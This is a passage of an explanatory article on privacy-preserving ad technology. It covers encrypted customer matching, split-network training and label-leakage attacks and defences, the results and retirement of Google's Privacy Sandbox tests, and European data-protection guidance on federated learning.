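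Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so neither company can work out the other's secret power. The platform learns nothing about Dee except that the shop has one more customer, and the shop learns equally little about Ana.

Encrypted matching already has an industry standard, called PAIR. IAB Tech Lab (2024), which sets technical standards for digital advertising, launched the protocol after Google donated it. Advertisers and publishers use PAIR to match their customer lists and show ads to the people on both, but it doesn't cover joint training. Version 1.1 followed in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab releases PAIR 1.1 protocol to simplify encrypted data matching* (2025).

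### Training one network in two halves

For each shared customer, a training step works as follows.

1. The platform feeds its facts about the customer through its half of the network, which produces a short list of numbers, h. It sends h to the shop.
2. The shop combines h with its own facts and calculates the probability of a purchase, p.
3. The shop compares p with what the customer did and adjusts its half of the network.
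4. The shop works out how the error would change with each number in h. This is the gradient, g, and the shop sends it back.
5. The platform uses g to adjust its own half.

If z is the number that the logistic function turns into p, and y is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, the gradient is

g = (p − y) × ∂z/∂h.

Suppose h has two numbers and the shop calculates z = h₁ + 2h₂ + s, where s comes from the shop's own data about the customer. Ben bought something and Cai did not.

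| Number | Ben | Cai | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's list h | 0.5, −1 | 1, −1.5 | Both |
| Shop's own part s | −3 | −3 | Shop |
| Predicted probability p | 1.1% | 0.7% | Shop |
| Purchase y | 1 | 0 | Shop |
| Gradient g | −0.99, −1.98 | +0.007, +0.013 | Both |

The browsing history stays with the platform and the sales record stays with the shop. Only h and g cross between them.

### How much does joint training gain?

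*FedAds* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2023) is the first benchmark for predicting purchases this way. Researchers had previously split the columns of public datasets between two imaginary companies. *FedAds* uses records from a live Alibaba business in which an app sells ad space to Alibaba's advertising platform. Alibaba owns both, but they are not allowed to share data on users' behaviour.

The advertising platform stands in for the shop. It has data on who bought the advertised item within 24 hours of a click, along with 16 features, including past purchases. The app has seven features, including the ads a person clicked before. The data covers 11.3 million clicks by 4.1 million people in one month, and 0.6% of the clicks led to a purchase. To simulate a small overlap between customer lists, the researchers removed the app's features from 80% of the training clicks.

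| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Advertising platform alone | 0.609 |
| Joint, matched clicks only | 0.620 |
| Joint, with unmatched clicks added | 0.630–0.645 |
| Joint, if every click were matched | 0.658 |

Joint training on the matched clicks raised AUC by 1.1 points, a large gain by industry standards. Adding the unmatched clicks raised it by up to another 2.5 points, but joint training may explain little of that second gain. The advertising platform could have trained on the unmatched clicks by itself, and the benchmark does not seem to test that.

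Purchases were also very hard to predict. A model that gave every click the average purchase rate, rounded to 0.6%, would have a log loss between 0.034 and 0.039, depending on the exact rate before rounding. The joint model's log loss was 0.0389, so its probabilities were at best slightly more accurate than using the average for every click.

Joint training can also make predictions worse for people who appear in only one company's records. *FedUD*, another Alibaba study, predicted clicks using 563 million ad displays from a news feed and extra features from a media platform.

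| Model | AUC, matched | AUC, unmatched | AUC, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News feed alone | 0.8032 | 0.7909 | 0.7996 |
| Ordinary joint training | 0.8102 | 0.7761 | 0.7990 |
| FedUD | 0.8121 | 0.7952 | 0.8057 |

Ordinary joint training gained 0.7 points for matched users but lost 1.5 for the rest, so there was no overall benefit. FedUD adds a small network that learns from matched users to predict the list h that the partner would have sent, then uses that prediction for everyone else. It would be simpler to keep the old model for unmatched users, but scores from two models may not be comparable in the same auction.

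### Making predictions without the partner

The finished network is still in two halves, so each prediction needs a message from the partner while the page loads. Li, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical Semi-Federated Learning for Efficient Online Advertising*, consider this too demanding for live ad systems, which receive millions of requests per second. They instead use the joint model to train a second model that needs only one company's features.

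The 2026 version of the study tested this on two public click datasets with artificially divided columns. On matched users in the Criteo data, AUC was 0.7734 for a model trained alone, 0.7844 for the joint model and 0.7758 for the taught model. The taught model kept about a fifth of the joint model's gain. On the Avazu data, the taught model scored higher than the joint model (0.7127 against 0.7082), possibly because it also learned from unmatched users.

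Wei and colleagues report that accuracy fell too drastically with a taught model for Alibaba to accept. Their design exchanges lists live, which is probably easier for two parts of one group than for separate companies.

Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* that very few vertical systems are in real use. In a large collection of databases built from Wikidata, they found that only 0.2% of potential partner pairs had fully matching records. That figure is weak evidence about advertising, where both companies often hold the same person's email address or phone number, but even there it is normal for only some of their records to match.

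### How the gradients reveal who bought

In the example above, Ben's gradient is almost 150 times as long as Cai's and points in the opposite direction. Purchases are rare, so the model gives everyone a low probability of buying, which makes the error p − y close to −1 for a buyer and close to 0 for anyone else. The platform knows which customer each gradient belongs to, so it can tell that Ben bought something.

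This is called label leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, using public ad data from Criteo with clicks as the secret labels. The attacker followed the training protocol and tried to infer the labels using only the gradients it received. Ranking people by the length of their gradients gave an AUC above 0.9 throughout the part of training they examined. Comparing the gradients' directions gave an AUC of 1, which means the attack perfectly separated people who clicked from those who didn't.

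For the direction test, the researchers gave the attacker the gradient of one person known to have clicked. A platform could easily get the equivalent by having an employee buy something from the shop. It could also sort the gradients into two groups pointing in opposite directions and assume that the smaller group comes from buyers, which requires no known example.

Labels can leak even when purchases are common. Suppose half of all customers buy, and a tenth of the non-buyers look just as interested as the buyers. The best possible model gives everyone who looks interested a 91% chance of buying. Its error is then 9% for every buyer and zero for nine in ten non-buyers.

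The usual form of differential privacy does not fit this problem well, because both companies know whose records are in each batch and every gradient concerns one person. Li and colleagues therefore developed Marvell, which adds noise designed to make buyers' and non-buyers' gradients hard to tell apart. It adds extra noise along the line between the two groups' average gradients, and the amount of noise can differ between the groups.

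Marvell relies on a limit that applies to any attack on a single gradient. Let K be the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the groups' noisy gradients, a measure of how different they look. For K below 4, no attack can have an AUC above

1/2 + √K/2 − K/8.

At K = 0.04, for example, the limit is 0.595. But Marvell's noise calculation assumes that the gradients follow bell curves, which is only an approximation. The paper also leaves open whether an attacker could combine gradients from the same person over many training steps. Large ad models usually go through their data only once, which makes combining gradients harder.

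On images of skin lesions, Marvell brought both attacks close to random guessing. With ordinary noise, the direction attack's AUC stayed above 0.9 even at high noise levels, because the noise was spread evenly in all directions rather than concentrated along the one the attack relied on.

### What the defences cost

Wei and colleagues tested three defences on their purchase data. The attacker waited until training ended, sorted the lists h into two clusters and assumed the smaller cluster was the buyers. This can work because the gradients train the platform's half to separate buyers from everyone else.

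| Defence | Change in the attacker's AUC | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.620 |
| Noise from standard differential privacy | −5.7% | 0.602 |
| MixPro | −11.3% | 0.602 |
| Marvell | −24.7% | 0.601 |

MixPro, the researchers' own method, blends each customer's gradient with the gradient of another customer chosen at random, then turns the result towards the batch average. It does little to protect buyers because the other customer is nearly always a non-buyer, so the blended gradient still stands out.

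All three defences lowered the model's AUC by nearly two points, to below the 0.609 that the advertising platform achieved alone, so the platform would have done better not to cooperate. The privacy gain is also hard to judge, because the benchmark gives only relative changes in the attacker's success. If the attack had a perfect AUC of 1 without any defence, Marvell would have reduced it to 0.75.

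A newer proposal gives the company with the labels more of the network's layers. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers mostly describe the input, while the later layers connect it to the label. Moving the dividing point by three layers made attacks based on the lists h no better than guessing and improved the model's predictions.

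These tests used images rather than ad data, and the defence is only partial because the company with the labels still has to return gradients. Li and colleagues found that labels leaked consistently even from the gradients of the first layer. Attacks are also improving. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs no known labels and withstands common defences such as gradient noise and compression.

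### Returning only a sum

Pinterest's approach, described in *Privacy Preserving Conversion Modeling in Data Clean Room* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), is for advertisers that don't want to reveal their sales to the platform. The advertiser puts its purchase records in a data clean room, a secure environment that both companies trust. The approach avoids sending a gradient for each person.

1. For each click, Pinterest calculates z and how z would change with each trainable number in its model. It sends both to the clean room.
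2. The clean room matches the clicks with purchases and calculates each error, p − y.
3. It multiplies each error by the values Pinterest sent for that click, adds up the results for tens of thousands of clicks and returns only the sum.

The whole model stays at Pinterest, so Pinterest can make live predictions without a partner. But training all 200 million of the model's numbers creates so much network traffic that one day's data from a large advertiser would take about 2.5 days to process over a fast connection. Pinterest instead trains a small add-on with 2 million numbers, which takes less than an hour. Compared with a model that had no purchase data from these advertisers, the add-on raised AUC by 3.44%, and training the full model raised it by 3.63%.

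But summing alone does not hide the purchases. Suppose a batch has two clicks, the model has two trainable numbers, and Pinterest sent (1, 2) for the first click and (3, 1) for the second. If the errors are e₁ and e₂, the clean room returns e₁ + 3e₂ and 2e₁ + e₂. Pinterest can solve these two equations for both errors and see who bought. With 2 million trainable numbers and tens of thousands of clicks, it has far more equations than unknowns.

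The design therefore lets the advertiser protect the labels with randomised response, which flips about 5% of them at an epsilon of 3. Without a correction for the flips, AUC fell by 8.3% and the predicted probabilities were four times too high. With the correction, AUC fell by 0.5% and the predictions were calibrated. At an epsilon of 5, AUC fell by 0.2% with the correction.

The inflated predictions imply that about 1.5% of the clicks led to a purchase. If so, only about a quarter of the purchases recorded in the noisy data would be real at an epsilon of 3, which gives buyers reasonable deniability. At an epsilon of 5, about 70% would be real. The noise is in the labels themselves, so it protects them whatever the platform does with the gradients, and the objection to ordinary differential privacy does not apply.

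The loss is much smaller than in Google's tests of randomised response, perhaps because Pinterest had over 10 billion records and a model already trained on other advertisers' sales. It is also small compared with the gain. At Alibaba, the company that already knew the purchases gained a few extra features, whereas Pinterest gained purchase records it had never had. Joint training is therefore most likely to remain worthwhile under privacy protection when the partner supplies the outcomes, such as purchases. Pinterest expects the method to cut these advertisers' cost per purchase or similar action by more than 10%, but this forecast is based on other live tests.

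### Matching can reveal who is a customer

Standard private set intersection reveals to both companies which customers they have in common. If the advertiser is a clinic or a debt adviser, the platform learns something sensitive about Ben and Cai before training starts.

*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposes training on everyone who appears in either company's list. Further rounds of encryption and shuffling give each person a code that both companies can use, without showing either company which codes belong to shared customers. If a code belongs to someone the platform doesn't know, the platform sends the features of a randomly chosen real user, and the shop enters "no purchase" for anyone it doesn't know. These fake records make purchases look rarer than they are, so the companies have to correct the predictions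 afterwards. Both companies still learn how many customers they share.

Even that number can help identify individual customers. *AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) tested attacks on Taobao ad data in which one company repeated the matching with different lists. The company identified individual customers even though each run returned only a count or a total amount spent. Adding noise to the results made this harder, but the protection weakened with more runs.

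Matching on several identifiers increases the risk. Companies often match customers by email address first, then try phone numbers for the rest. *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, found that an attack on an existing protocol succeeded in 6.6% of cases with four identifiers, up from 2.5%. The study's own protocol hides which identifier matched whom, and both companies add dummy customers to blur the size of the overlap. A company could still find the true size by leaving out its dummies, so each side has to run the program on secure hardware that proves it added them. The protocol can process two million records with three identifiers in about two minutes. TikTok designed it for measuring ad results, but training needs the same kind of matching.

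## What happened when private ad selection was tried on live traffic?

Researchers have tested most private advertising methods on stored data or with small groups of volunteers. The largest trial on live traffic was Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that Google built into its Chrome browser to replace third-party cookies. A third-party cookie is an identifier that an advertising company stores in the browser and reads on every website that carries its code, so the company can link a person's visits to different sites. Google announced the project in 2019 and said in early 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting these cookies. Advertising companies tested the new tools in 2024. Google retired most of the tools in October 2025, and Chrome still supports third-party cookies.

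### How Chrome chose the ads

With Topics, the simpler of the two tools for personalising ads, Chrome worked out a person's broad interests from the sites they visited. Each week it kept the five main categories and added a random one. The economist Garrett Johnson gives hockey, news and cats as examples of categories. When a page requested ads, the browser shared some of these categories with advertisers, occasionally including a random one, but not the sites the person had visited.

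Protected Audience was designed for retargeting, which means showing people ads for websites they have already visited. It worked roughly as follows.

1. A person looks at tents in an online shop. The shop's advertising company asks the browser to add the person to an interest group, such as "viewed tents", and the browser stores this.
2. The person later opens a news site with an ad slot. The advertising company scores the page without knowing about the tents.
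3. A separate server gives the browser a score for the interest group and the ad.
4. The browser runs the company's bidding code, which combines the two scores into a bid. It then holds an auction among all the interest groups it has stored.
5. The browser shows the winning ad and sends out a limited report.

The news site should not learn that its reader looked at tents, and the advertising company should not learn which of the shop's visitors is reading the news.

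### What the bidding models lost

Criteo, which specialises in retargeting, built the CriteoPrivateAds dataset of 100 million ad displays to show how these rules affect a bidding model. Sebbar and colleagues sorted the model's features by what Protected Audience would allow.

| Information | Features (approximate) | Under Protected Audience |
|---|---|---|
| The person's behaviour across different websites | 80 | Not available |
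| The person's behaviour on one website | 30 | Available for bidding, but limited to 12 bits in the training data |
| Activity across advertisers, such as how recently the browser joined a group | 10 | Available only inside the browser, with the same 12-bit limit for training |
| The ad and the interest group | 10 | Available |
| The page and the request | 10 | Available, but only for scoring the page |

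The model lost more than half of its features. It also could no longer freely combine the remaining ones, because one server scored the page and another scored the person. Suppose a hiking article triples the odds that a typical reader will click on a tent ad. If the browser adds the two scores, the article triples the predicted odds for everyone, including someone who bought a tent yesterday. A model that uses information about the person and the page together can learn that the article makes no difference to that reader.

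The third loss was in the training data, where about 40 features had to share 12 bits. That is enough for twelve yes-or-no answers, or three facts with 16 levels each. A company could note whether someone had put a tent in their shopping cart, but would soon run out of space to record how often they had looked at it and at what price.

Sebbar and colleagues consider the separate scores the most harmful limit on learning from the remaining features, ahead of the 12-bit limit and the noise, but they do not measure how much each one reduces accuracy. Their records come from browsers with cookies, so researchers can use the dataset to simulate Protected Audience but not to see how people responded to ads that Protected Audience chose.

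### Who ran the live tests

In an early trial of Protected Audience in 2022, the advertising company RTB House put 1.2 million users into interest groups and showed over 7 million ads, according to *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026). RTB House noticed only two other companies running tests, Google and Criteo, and found that most publishers did not know about the trials.

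The 2024 tests were much larger, partly because of a competition case. In early 2021, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining whether removing cookies would give Google's advertising business an unfair advantage. In response, Google promised to limit its own use of data for advertising, not to discriminate against rivals, and to involve the regulator and the industry in the design (Clifford Chance, *UK competition authority releases Google Privacy Sandbox commitments*, 2025). Google also agreed to evaluate how well the tools worked.

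According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), the tests shared a design in which Chrome randomly assigned browsers to groups and gave each group a label that advertising companies could read.

| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Cookies | Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 1% | Used | Not used for choosing ads |
| Label only | 7.5% | Present, but testers were to ignore them | Used |
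| Treatment | 0.75% | Removed | Used |
| Control 2 | 0.25% | Removed | Removed |

Google and 23 other organisations submitted results. Google tested Topics, Protected Audience and a measurement tool together from late January to early March 2024. It stood to gain from a good result because it owned the browser, the tools and a large advertising business.

Criteo had the opposite interest, as its business relied heavily on cookies, and it was lobbying for changes to the Sandbox. Its eight-week test ran from March to May and covered most of its 18,000 advertisers and 1,200 publishers, with over 100 million ad displays a week.

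Two studies came from three academic economists who had no ad business of their own but depended on companies for data. *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting* (Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu, 2024) used data from a company that buys ads for more than 2,000 advertisers. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) studied publishers, using data from a firm that manages ad space. It covered over 200 million ad displays on more than 5,000 publishers' sites.

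Google paid grants to some testers. The CMA saw little risk of distortion, because the amount did not depend on what the testers did.

### Clicks, conversions and the price of each

Kobayashi and colleagues found that Privacy Sandbox recovered 46.3% of the clicks that retargeting lost without cookies, and 43.5% of the lost click-through conversions (purchases or similar actions that follow a click). According to the CMA, clicks with the Sandbox were still 50% lower than with cookies. Together, the two click figures imply that clicks would have fallen by about 93% with neither cookies nor the Sandbox.

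The gap was much smaller per dollar spent. Advertisers got 86.4% as many clicks per dollar as with cookies and 81.8% as many click-through conversions, so a click cost about 16% more and a conversion about 22% more. But there were half as many clicks, so even at the higher price advertisers spent about 42% less, and much less money reached publishers.

The loss also looks smaller as a share of everything the advertisers sold. With cookies, retargeting raised their total conversions by 4.6%, so losing it completely would reduce that total by about 4.4%. The CMA reports that Protected Audience reduced this loss to about 3.6%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Many people who click on a retargeted ad would probably have bought something anyway, so counting click-through conversions overstates what advertisers stood to lose.

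Other companies reported worse results for clicks. Four testers, including Kobayashi and colleagues, found that the share of displays that led to a click fell by between 12% and 67%. Two advertising companies paid 48% and 124% more per click. One found that the conversion rate fell by 56%.

Google's results look better, partly because of how it presented them. *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reports an 89% "recovery" of advertiser spending on Google Ads and 86% on Display & Video 360, another Google buying platform. "Recovery" here means spending as a percentage of its level with cookies, not the share of lost spending that the Sandbox restored. Without the Sandbox, spending would have been about 10 points lower on both platforms, so the Sandbox restored roughly half of the loss. For campaigns that relied only on retargeting, spending was 55%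 of its usual level on Google Ads and 49% on Display & Video 360.

Google also highlighted campaigns designed to produce conversions, where conversions per dollar were 97% and 95% of normal. Across all campaigns, according to the CMA, the drop was 3% on Google Ads but 32% on Display & Video 360. Some of the drop may be due to how Google counted conversions. It used its usual methods, including cookies, in the control group and Attribution Reporting in the treatment group. With this Sandbox tool, the browser matches an ad to a later purchase and sends a report that is limited, noisy or combined with others. The tool tends to miss conversions, so some sales could be missing from the results.

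Missing conversions were a serious problem for campaigns on other companies' websites. On two of three Google products, Attribution Reporting's count was off by more than 20% for over two thirds of campaigns that counted purchases after a click. For purchases after someone had only seen an ad, it was that far off for over 95% of campaigns. Other testers found that less noise helped considerably and generally wanted the highest privacy budget available.

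Topics contributed little. Three buyers who tested whether it improved on Protected Audience or on other signals found minimal gains. Two companies that sell ad space measured about 4% more revenue per ad displayed with Topics than with information about the page alone, but requests that came with Topics may have been worth more to begin with. Only a minority of requests came with Topics.

In the first study of how people perceive Privacy Sandbox ads, *Privacy settings and ad perception* (2026), participants found them less relevant than cookie-based ads and were less inclined to buy.

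### What publishers lost

Nearly every test found a large drop in publishers' income. The table compares the Sandbox with cookies.

| Test | What the tester measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AdSense | Revenue per display | −15% |
| Google, Ad Manager | Revenue per display | −27% |
| Ten other testers, median | Revenue per display | −30% |
| Gu and colleagues | Publisher revenue | About −28% |
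| Criteo | Publisher revenue, where publishers had fully adopted the Sandbox | −60% |

Criteo's *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* applies the 60% loss to all of a publisher's revenue from Chrome. This is probably too pessimistic, because the test adjusted what Criteo's own advertisers spent, and most publishers also sell to buyers who depend less on retargeting. But even the smallest loss in the table is three times the 5% that, according to Criteo, Google had set as its limit.

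Gu and colleagues found that removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1% and that the Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of that loss, or just over one percentage point. Using Google's data, the CMA calculates that the Sandbox recovered about 11%. It suggests that the results differ because Gu and colleagues included ads that never appeared, while Google counted only those that did. The Sandbox slowed ads down, and Gu and colleagues found that it reduced the number delivered by 2.9%. If each remaining ad earned 2% more, total revenue would still fall by about 1%, but counting only the ads that appeared would show a 2% gain.

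However, the CMA's figures for Google do not fully agree. The CMA also reports that the Sandbox reduced Ad Manager's loss per display by 13 points, to 27%, which would be a recovery of about a third. The size of the benefit to publishers is therefore uncertain, but in every estimate the Sandbox falls well short of replacing cookies.

One publisher also tried alternative identifiers, which recognise people without cookies. They improved revenue by 9 percentage points in the median region, though the samples were small. That is several times the gain Gu and colleagues measured for the Sandbox, but it came from continuing to identify people.

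### Slower pages

Moving the auction into the browser made ads slower. Three companies that buy ads measured increases in delay of 19%, 115% to 152%, and about 200%. Index Exchange, which sells ad space, measured an increase of 28% for the average ad display. Google's test report gave no comparable figure.

EMARKETER's *Privacy Sandbox testers raise concerns about latency and signal loss* reports that the advertising company NextRoll told the CMA its bids took five times as long as the maximum it aims for with cookies. Mediavine, which manages ads for publishers, reported in AdExchanger's *Privacy Sandbox's latency issues will cost publishers* that ads took an extra 1,500 milliseconds when Protected Audience won the auction. That delay is about 15 times the response time of Meta's ranking model. Only 39% of these ads counted as viewable, since people may scroll past a slot or leave the page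 before the ad appears.

Choosing an ad on the device can be faster than this. PriCoRec's phone model is fast, but it belongs to one company and starts from a finished shortlist. Protected Audience, by contrast, had to fetch data and run code for several competing bidders while the page loaded. Criteo asked Google to move part of the bid calculation back to a server.

### How the CMA read the results

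The CMA treated the tests as a snapshot of tools still in development. Overall, it estimated that publishers earned around 30% less per ad shown without cookies, even with the Sandbox. Among the buyers' results, it gave most weight to those from Google, Criteo, and Kobayashi and colleagues. It gave more weight to the sellers' results as a whole because their methods were more alike.

The tests may have made the Sandbox look worse than it would have been after a full launch. Few sellers had adopted it, so buyers could bid for fewer ad slots, and bidding models had little data to learn from. In the label-only group, some testers competed against companies that still used cookies. Advertisers could also move their budgets to the other 90% of Chrome traffic, where cookies still worked.

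Other problems made the Sandbox look better. Companies that sold ad space often failed to pass on the labels, especially in the control group, so some of that group's spending went uncounted. Criteo estimated that this could inflate publishers' apparent revenue in the treatment group by about 50% relative to the control group. Google left out ad space that was not yet ready for the tools, and some buyers deliberately kept spending equal across the groups, which hid part of the publishers' loss.

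Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that low adoption by sellers explains much of the poor performance. The recovery was substantially higher per ad displayed than in total, which supports this. Johnson made the same argument about publishers in AdExchanger's *PAAPI could be as effective for retargeting as third parties cookies*, saying that advertisers would have adopted the tools if Google had removed cookies, and that publishers would then have earned more. The argument is plausible but untested. More participants would bring more bids but would not restore the 80 missing features, and the CMA warned that more use could worsen the delays.

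The tests therefore measured the whole system under difficult conditions. We can't tell from them how private ad selection alone affected a model's accuracy, because nobody ran the same bidding model with the same buyers and sellers, once with cookies and once with only the information that Protected Audience allowed.

### What the browser still leaked

Privacy researchers also found weaknesses in the tools. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies showing that companies could collect a person's Topics over time and use them to re-identify that person or link their visits to different sites.

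One week's topics reveal little about a visitor, but several weeks' topics together can reveal much more. Suppose there are 100 equally common topics and a site sees one per visitor each week. After one week, a visitor shares their topic with 1% of the others. After four weeks, if the topics were unrelated, only one visitor in 100 million would have the same sequence. Two sites with matching sequences could then conclude that they had the same visitor. In practice, each week adds less information because people's interests change slowly and many people share them. The random topics also make matching less certain. But a site that people visit often can collect topics for many weeks.

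Protected Audience had covert channels, which are unintended ways to pass information through side effects. An advertising company's code could read data stored in the browser but was not supposed to send it out freely. If the code could affect something a website could measure, such as how long an auction took, it could signal a yes or a no. Thirty-three such signals could give every person on Earth a different number. Grib and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers used weaknesses of this general kind to extract information about users or build stable identifiers.

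The reporting tools fared better. Researchers proved that Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation, which produces combined statistics, satisfy differential privacy. The proof covers only these two tools, and the guarantee would be weaker with a privacy budget as large as testers wanted.

The Sandbox is still better for privacy than third-party cookies, which reliably identify a browser from the second visit without an attack. But its tools did not reliably prevent tracking across websites, and preventing that tracking was the reason for accepting the lost revenue.

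### The retirement

On 22 July 2024, Google published its test results, dropped its plan to remove cookies and said it would let Chrome users choose instead. In April 2025 it abandoned the new choice prompt too.

On 17 October 2025, Anthony Chavez, the Google vice-president in charge, announced the end of Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting, Private Aggregation and On-Device Personalization, the Android system for training models on phones (*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez, 2025). He cited industry feedback about the tools' expected value and their low adoption. Google kept a few tools for logins, fraud prevention and cookie security, none of which selects ads.

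Grib and colleagues recorded the decline by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. They used an automated Chrome browser and noted which tools each site used before and after the browser accepted cookies. The figures below are for sites where the browser managed to click "accept", between 3,200 and 3,800 each week.

| Tool | June 2025 | January 2026 |
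|---|---|---|
| Protected Audience | About 8% of sites | Almost none |
| Shared Storage | About 20% | Almost none |
| Partitioned cookies | About 50% | About 50% |

Protected Audience had nearly disappeared by early August, more than two months before the retirement notice. Shared Storage, which let companies store data across websites, disappeared in late November when a single Google-owned domain stopped using it. Topics declined more slowly and was still on about 17% of sites in January. Of 265 organisations that had registered to use the restricted tools, only 41 were still using any Sandbox tool.

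Ordinary third-party cookies were on 75% of sites, or about 70% by another count in the same study. Google's advertising domain set them on about 55% of sites and used partitioned cookies on only 12%. A partitioned cookie is separate for each website, so a company cannot use it to follow someone from one site to another.

### Why it failed

Google's decision to keep cookies best explains the final collapse. Companies that could still use cookies had little reason to switch to slower tools that gave them less information. Grib and colleagues argue that the tools were failing anyway, because the decline began before the retirement notice. But Google had given up its plan to remove cookies almost a year before their first visits, and had confirmed that cookies would stay two months before them. Johnson's slides show that use of Topics had already dipped after Google gave up the plan.

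Lost revenue is one likely reason the cookies stayed, since the tests suggested that removing them would cost publishers about 30% of their income per display. Google changed its plan on the day it published its own results, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Less accurate predictions caused some of the lost revenue, but how much is unclear. In Kobayashi and colleagues' study, advertisers' clicks per dollar fell by 14% and their spending fell by 42%. This suggests that a shortage of ad space and bids reduced revenue more than poor ad choice did. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because a bidding model with less information about a person often bids less or not at all.

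Competition law made removing cookies harder still. Google's own sites depended less on cookies, so its rivals stood to lose more. The CMA estimated that using Attribution Reporting instead of cookies would cut revenue by up to 10% for Google Search and by 10% to 20% for YouTube. In Criteo's test, Google Ad Manager's share of spending rose from 23% to 83%. The new share is 3.6 times the original, not 360% higher as Criteo states. The CMA did not expect such a jump after a full launch, because few of Google's competitors had been ready for the test. Even so, the suspicion that the change would favour Google remained. In February 2025 Google declined to commit to using only the Sandbox for its own ad business, as Buaya (2025) describes in *Google admits major Privacy Sandbox failures in CMA report*.

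The CMA's concerns ended when Google dropped its plan to remove cookies, and the regulator released Google from its promises in October 2025. All 15 responses to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, some out of fear that Google could change its mind again, according to AdExchanger's *Google Pulls The Plug On Topics, PAAPI And Other Major Privacy Sandbox*.

Complexity also held back adoption. Criteo said that fewer than 55% of publishers had adopted the Sandbox, and that Google's competitors had to connect their publishers one by one. A purchase appeared in Attribution Reporting only if the ad buyer, the ad seller and often the shop had all changed their websites. Partitioned cookies, the only Sandbox tool that spread widely, needed just one extra setting in the code that creates a cookie. They also had the advantages of fitting into existing systems and working in other browsers.

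### Where the industry is heading

Google has since moved towards using more of the data it already holds. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that Google updated its privacy policy in October 2026 so that insights from Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape ads in AI Mode, its AI search service, when people have connected those apps. Google doesn't need third-party cookies to get this data because it runs the services that hold it. Independent publishers and advertising companies have no comparable data.

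The main surviving effort to create a shared standard for private advertising concerns measurement. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, is developing an interface called Attribution. Like Google's retired tool, it would let browsers help advertisers count purchases that follow an ad without tracking people across websites. It grew out of proposals from Apple, Meta and Mozilla, and was still a proposal when Google endorsed it in October 2025. Even if browsers adopt it, Attribution would help advertisers learn which campaigns work but would not choose ads, so it does not replace Topics or Protected Audience.

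## Does keeping data at its source satisfy the law and the people concerned?

Keeping data on the device does not exempt an advertising company from European privacy law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. The ePrivacy Directive protects the phone or computer itself, whether or not the information on it is personal. A company can comply with one law and still break the other.

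### Are model updates and trained models personal data?

Regulators say it depends on the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) jointly published *TechDispatch Federated Learning* in 2025. The paper examines whether there is personal data on the device, in the updates and in the finished model.

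Training a model on a person's clicks counts as processing personal data even if the clicks never leave the phone. The company behind the training still needs a legal basis, such as consent, and has to tell people what it is doing, use no more data than necessary and keep that data secure.

The legal status of the updates that devices send depends on whether someone could extract information about a person from them. EDPS and AEPD warn companies not to assume that updates are anonymous, but also write that reconstructing training data is complicated and works for only a fraction of it. The claim about reconstruction is too optimistic for ad models with an embedding table, where the changed rows point directly to the items a person saw. A company that receives such updates one by one would struggle to argue that they are anonymous. Secure aggregation strengthens its case, except for rows that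 only one person changed.

British advice is similar. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) tells organisations to assess whether an attacker could observe a single device's update or follow the model's changes over time. It suggests adding differential privacy to protect the output.

The main guidance on finished models comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make regulators apply the GDPR consistently. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers questions from the Irish regulator. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the data: that someone extracts their personal data from the model itself, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, even by accident.

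Regulators have to consider every means that anyone, including people who were never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it. A model that only employees can reach may therefore need less testing than a public one. Federated learning sends the model to every participating device, so that model is closer to a public one.

The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for, but it sets no maximum epsilon. It also says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. This is a problem for a company that trains at an epsilon of 10, because the case for an epsilon that large rests mostly on the failure of known attacks. An epsilon of 1 would be much stronger evidence of anonymity, though no single measure is conclusive. If the company's documents don't support its claim of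 anonymity, a regulator can find that it has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

The GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model as long as no personal data is involved. But to choose an ad for someone, the system feeds that person's history into the model, so the GDPR applies even if the model is anonymous.

Private methods could also affect companies that don't use them. A company that relies on its "legitimate interest" instead of consent must show that it couldn't achieve the same purpose less intrusively. If on-device training worked almost as well, copying records of everyone's behaviour to a server would be harder to justify. The company could reply that even a small loss of accuracy reduces its revenue, so the measured losses in accuracy may matter legally as well as commercially.

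### Does reading data on the device need consent?

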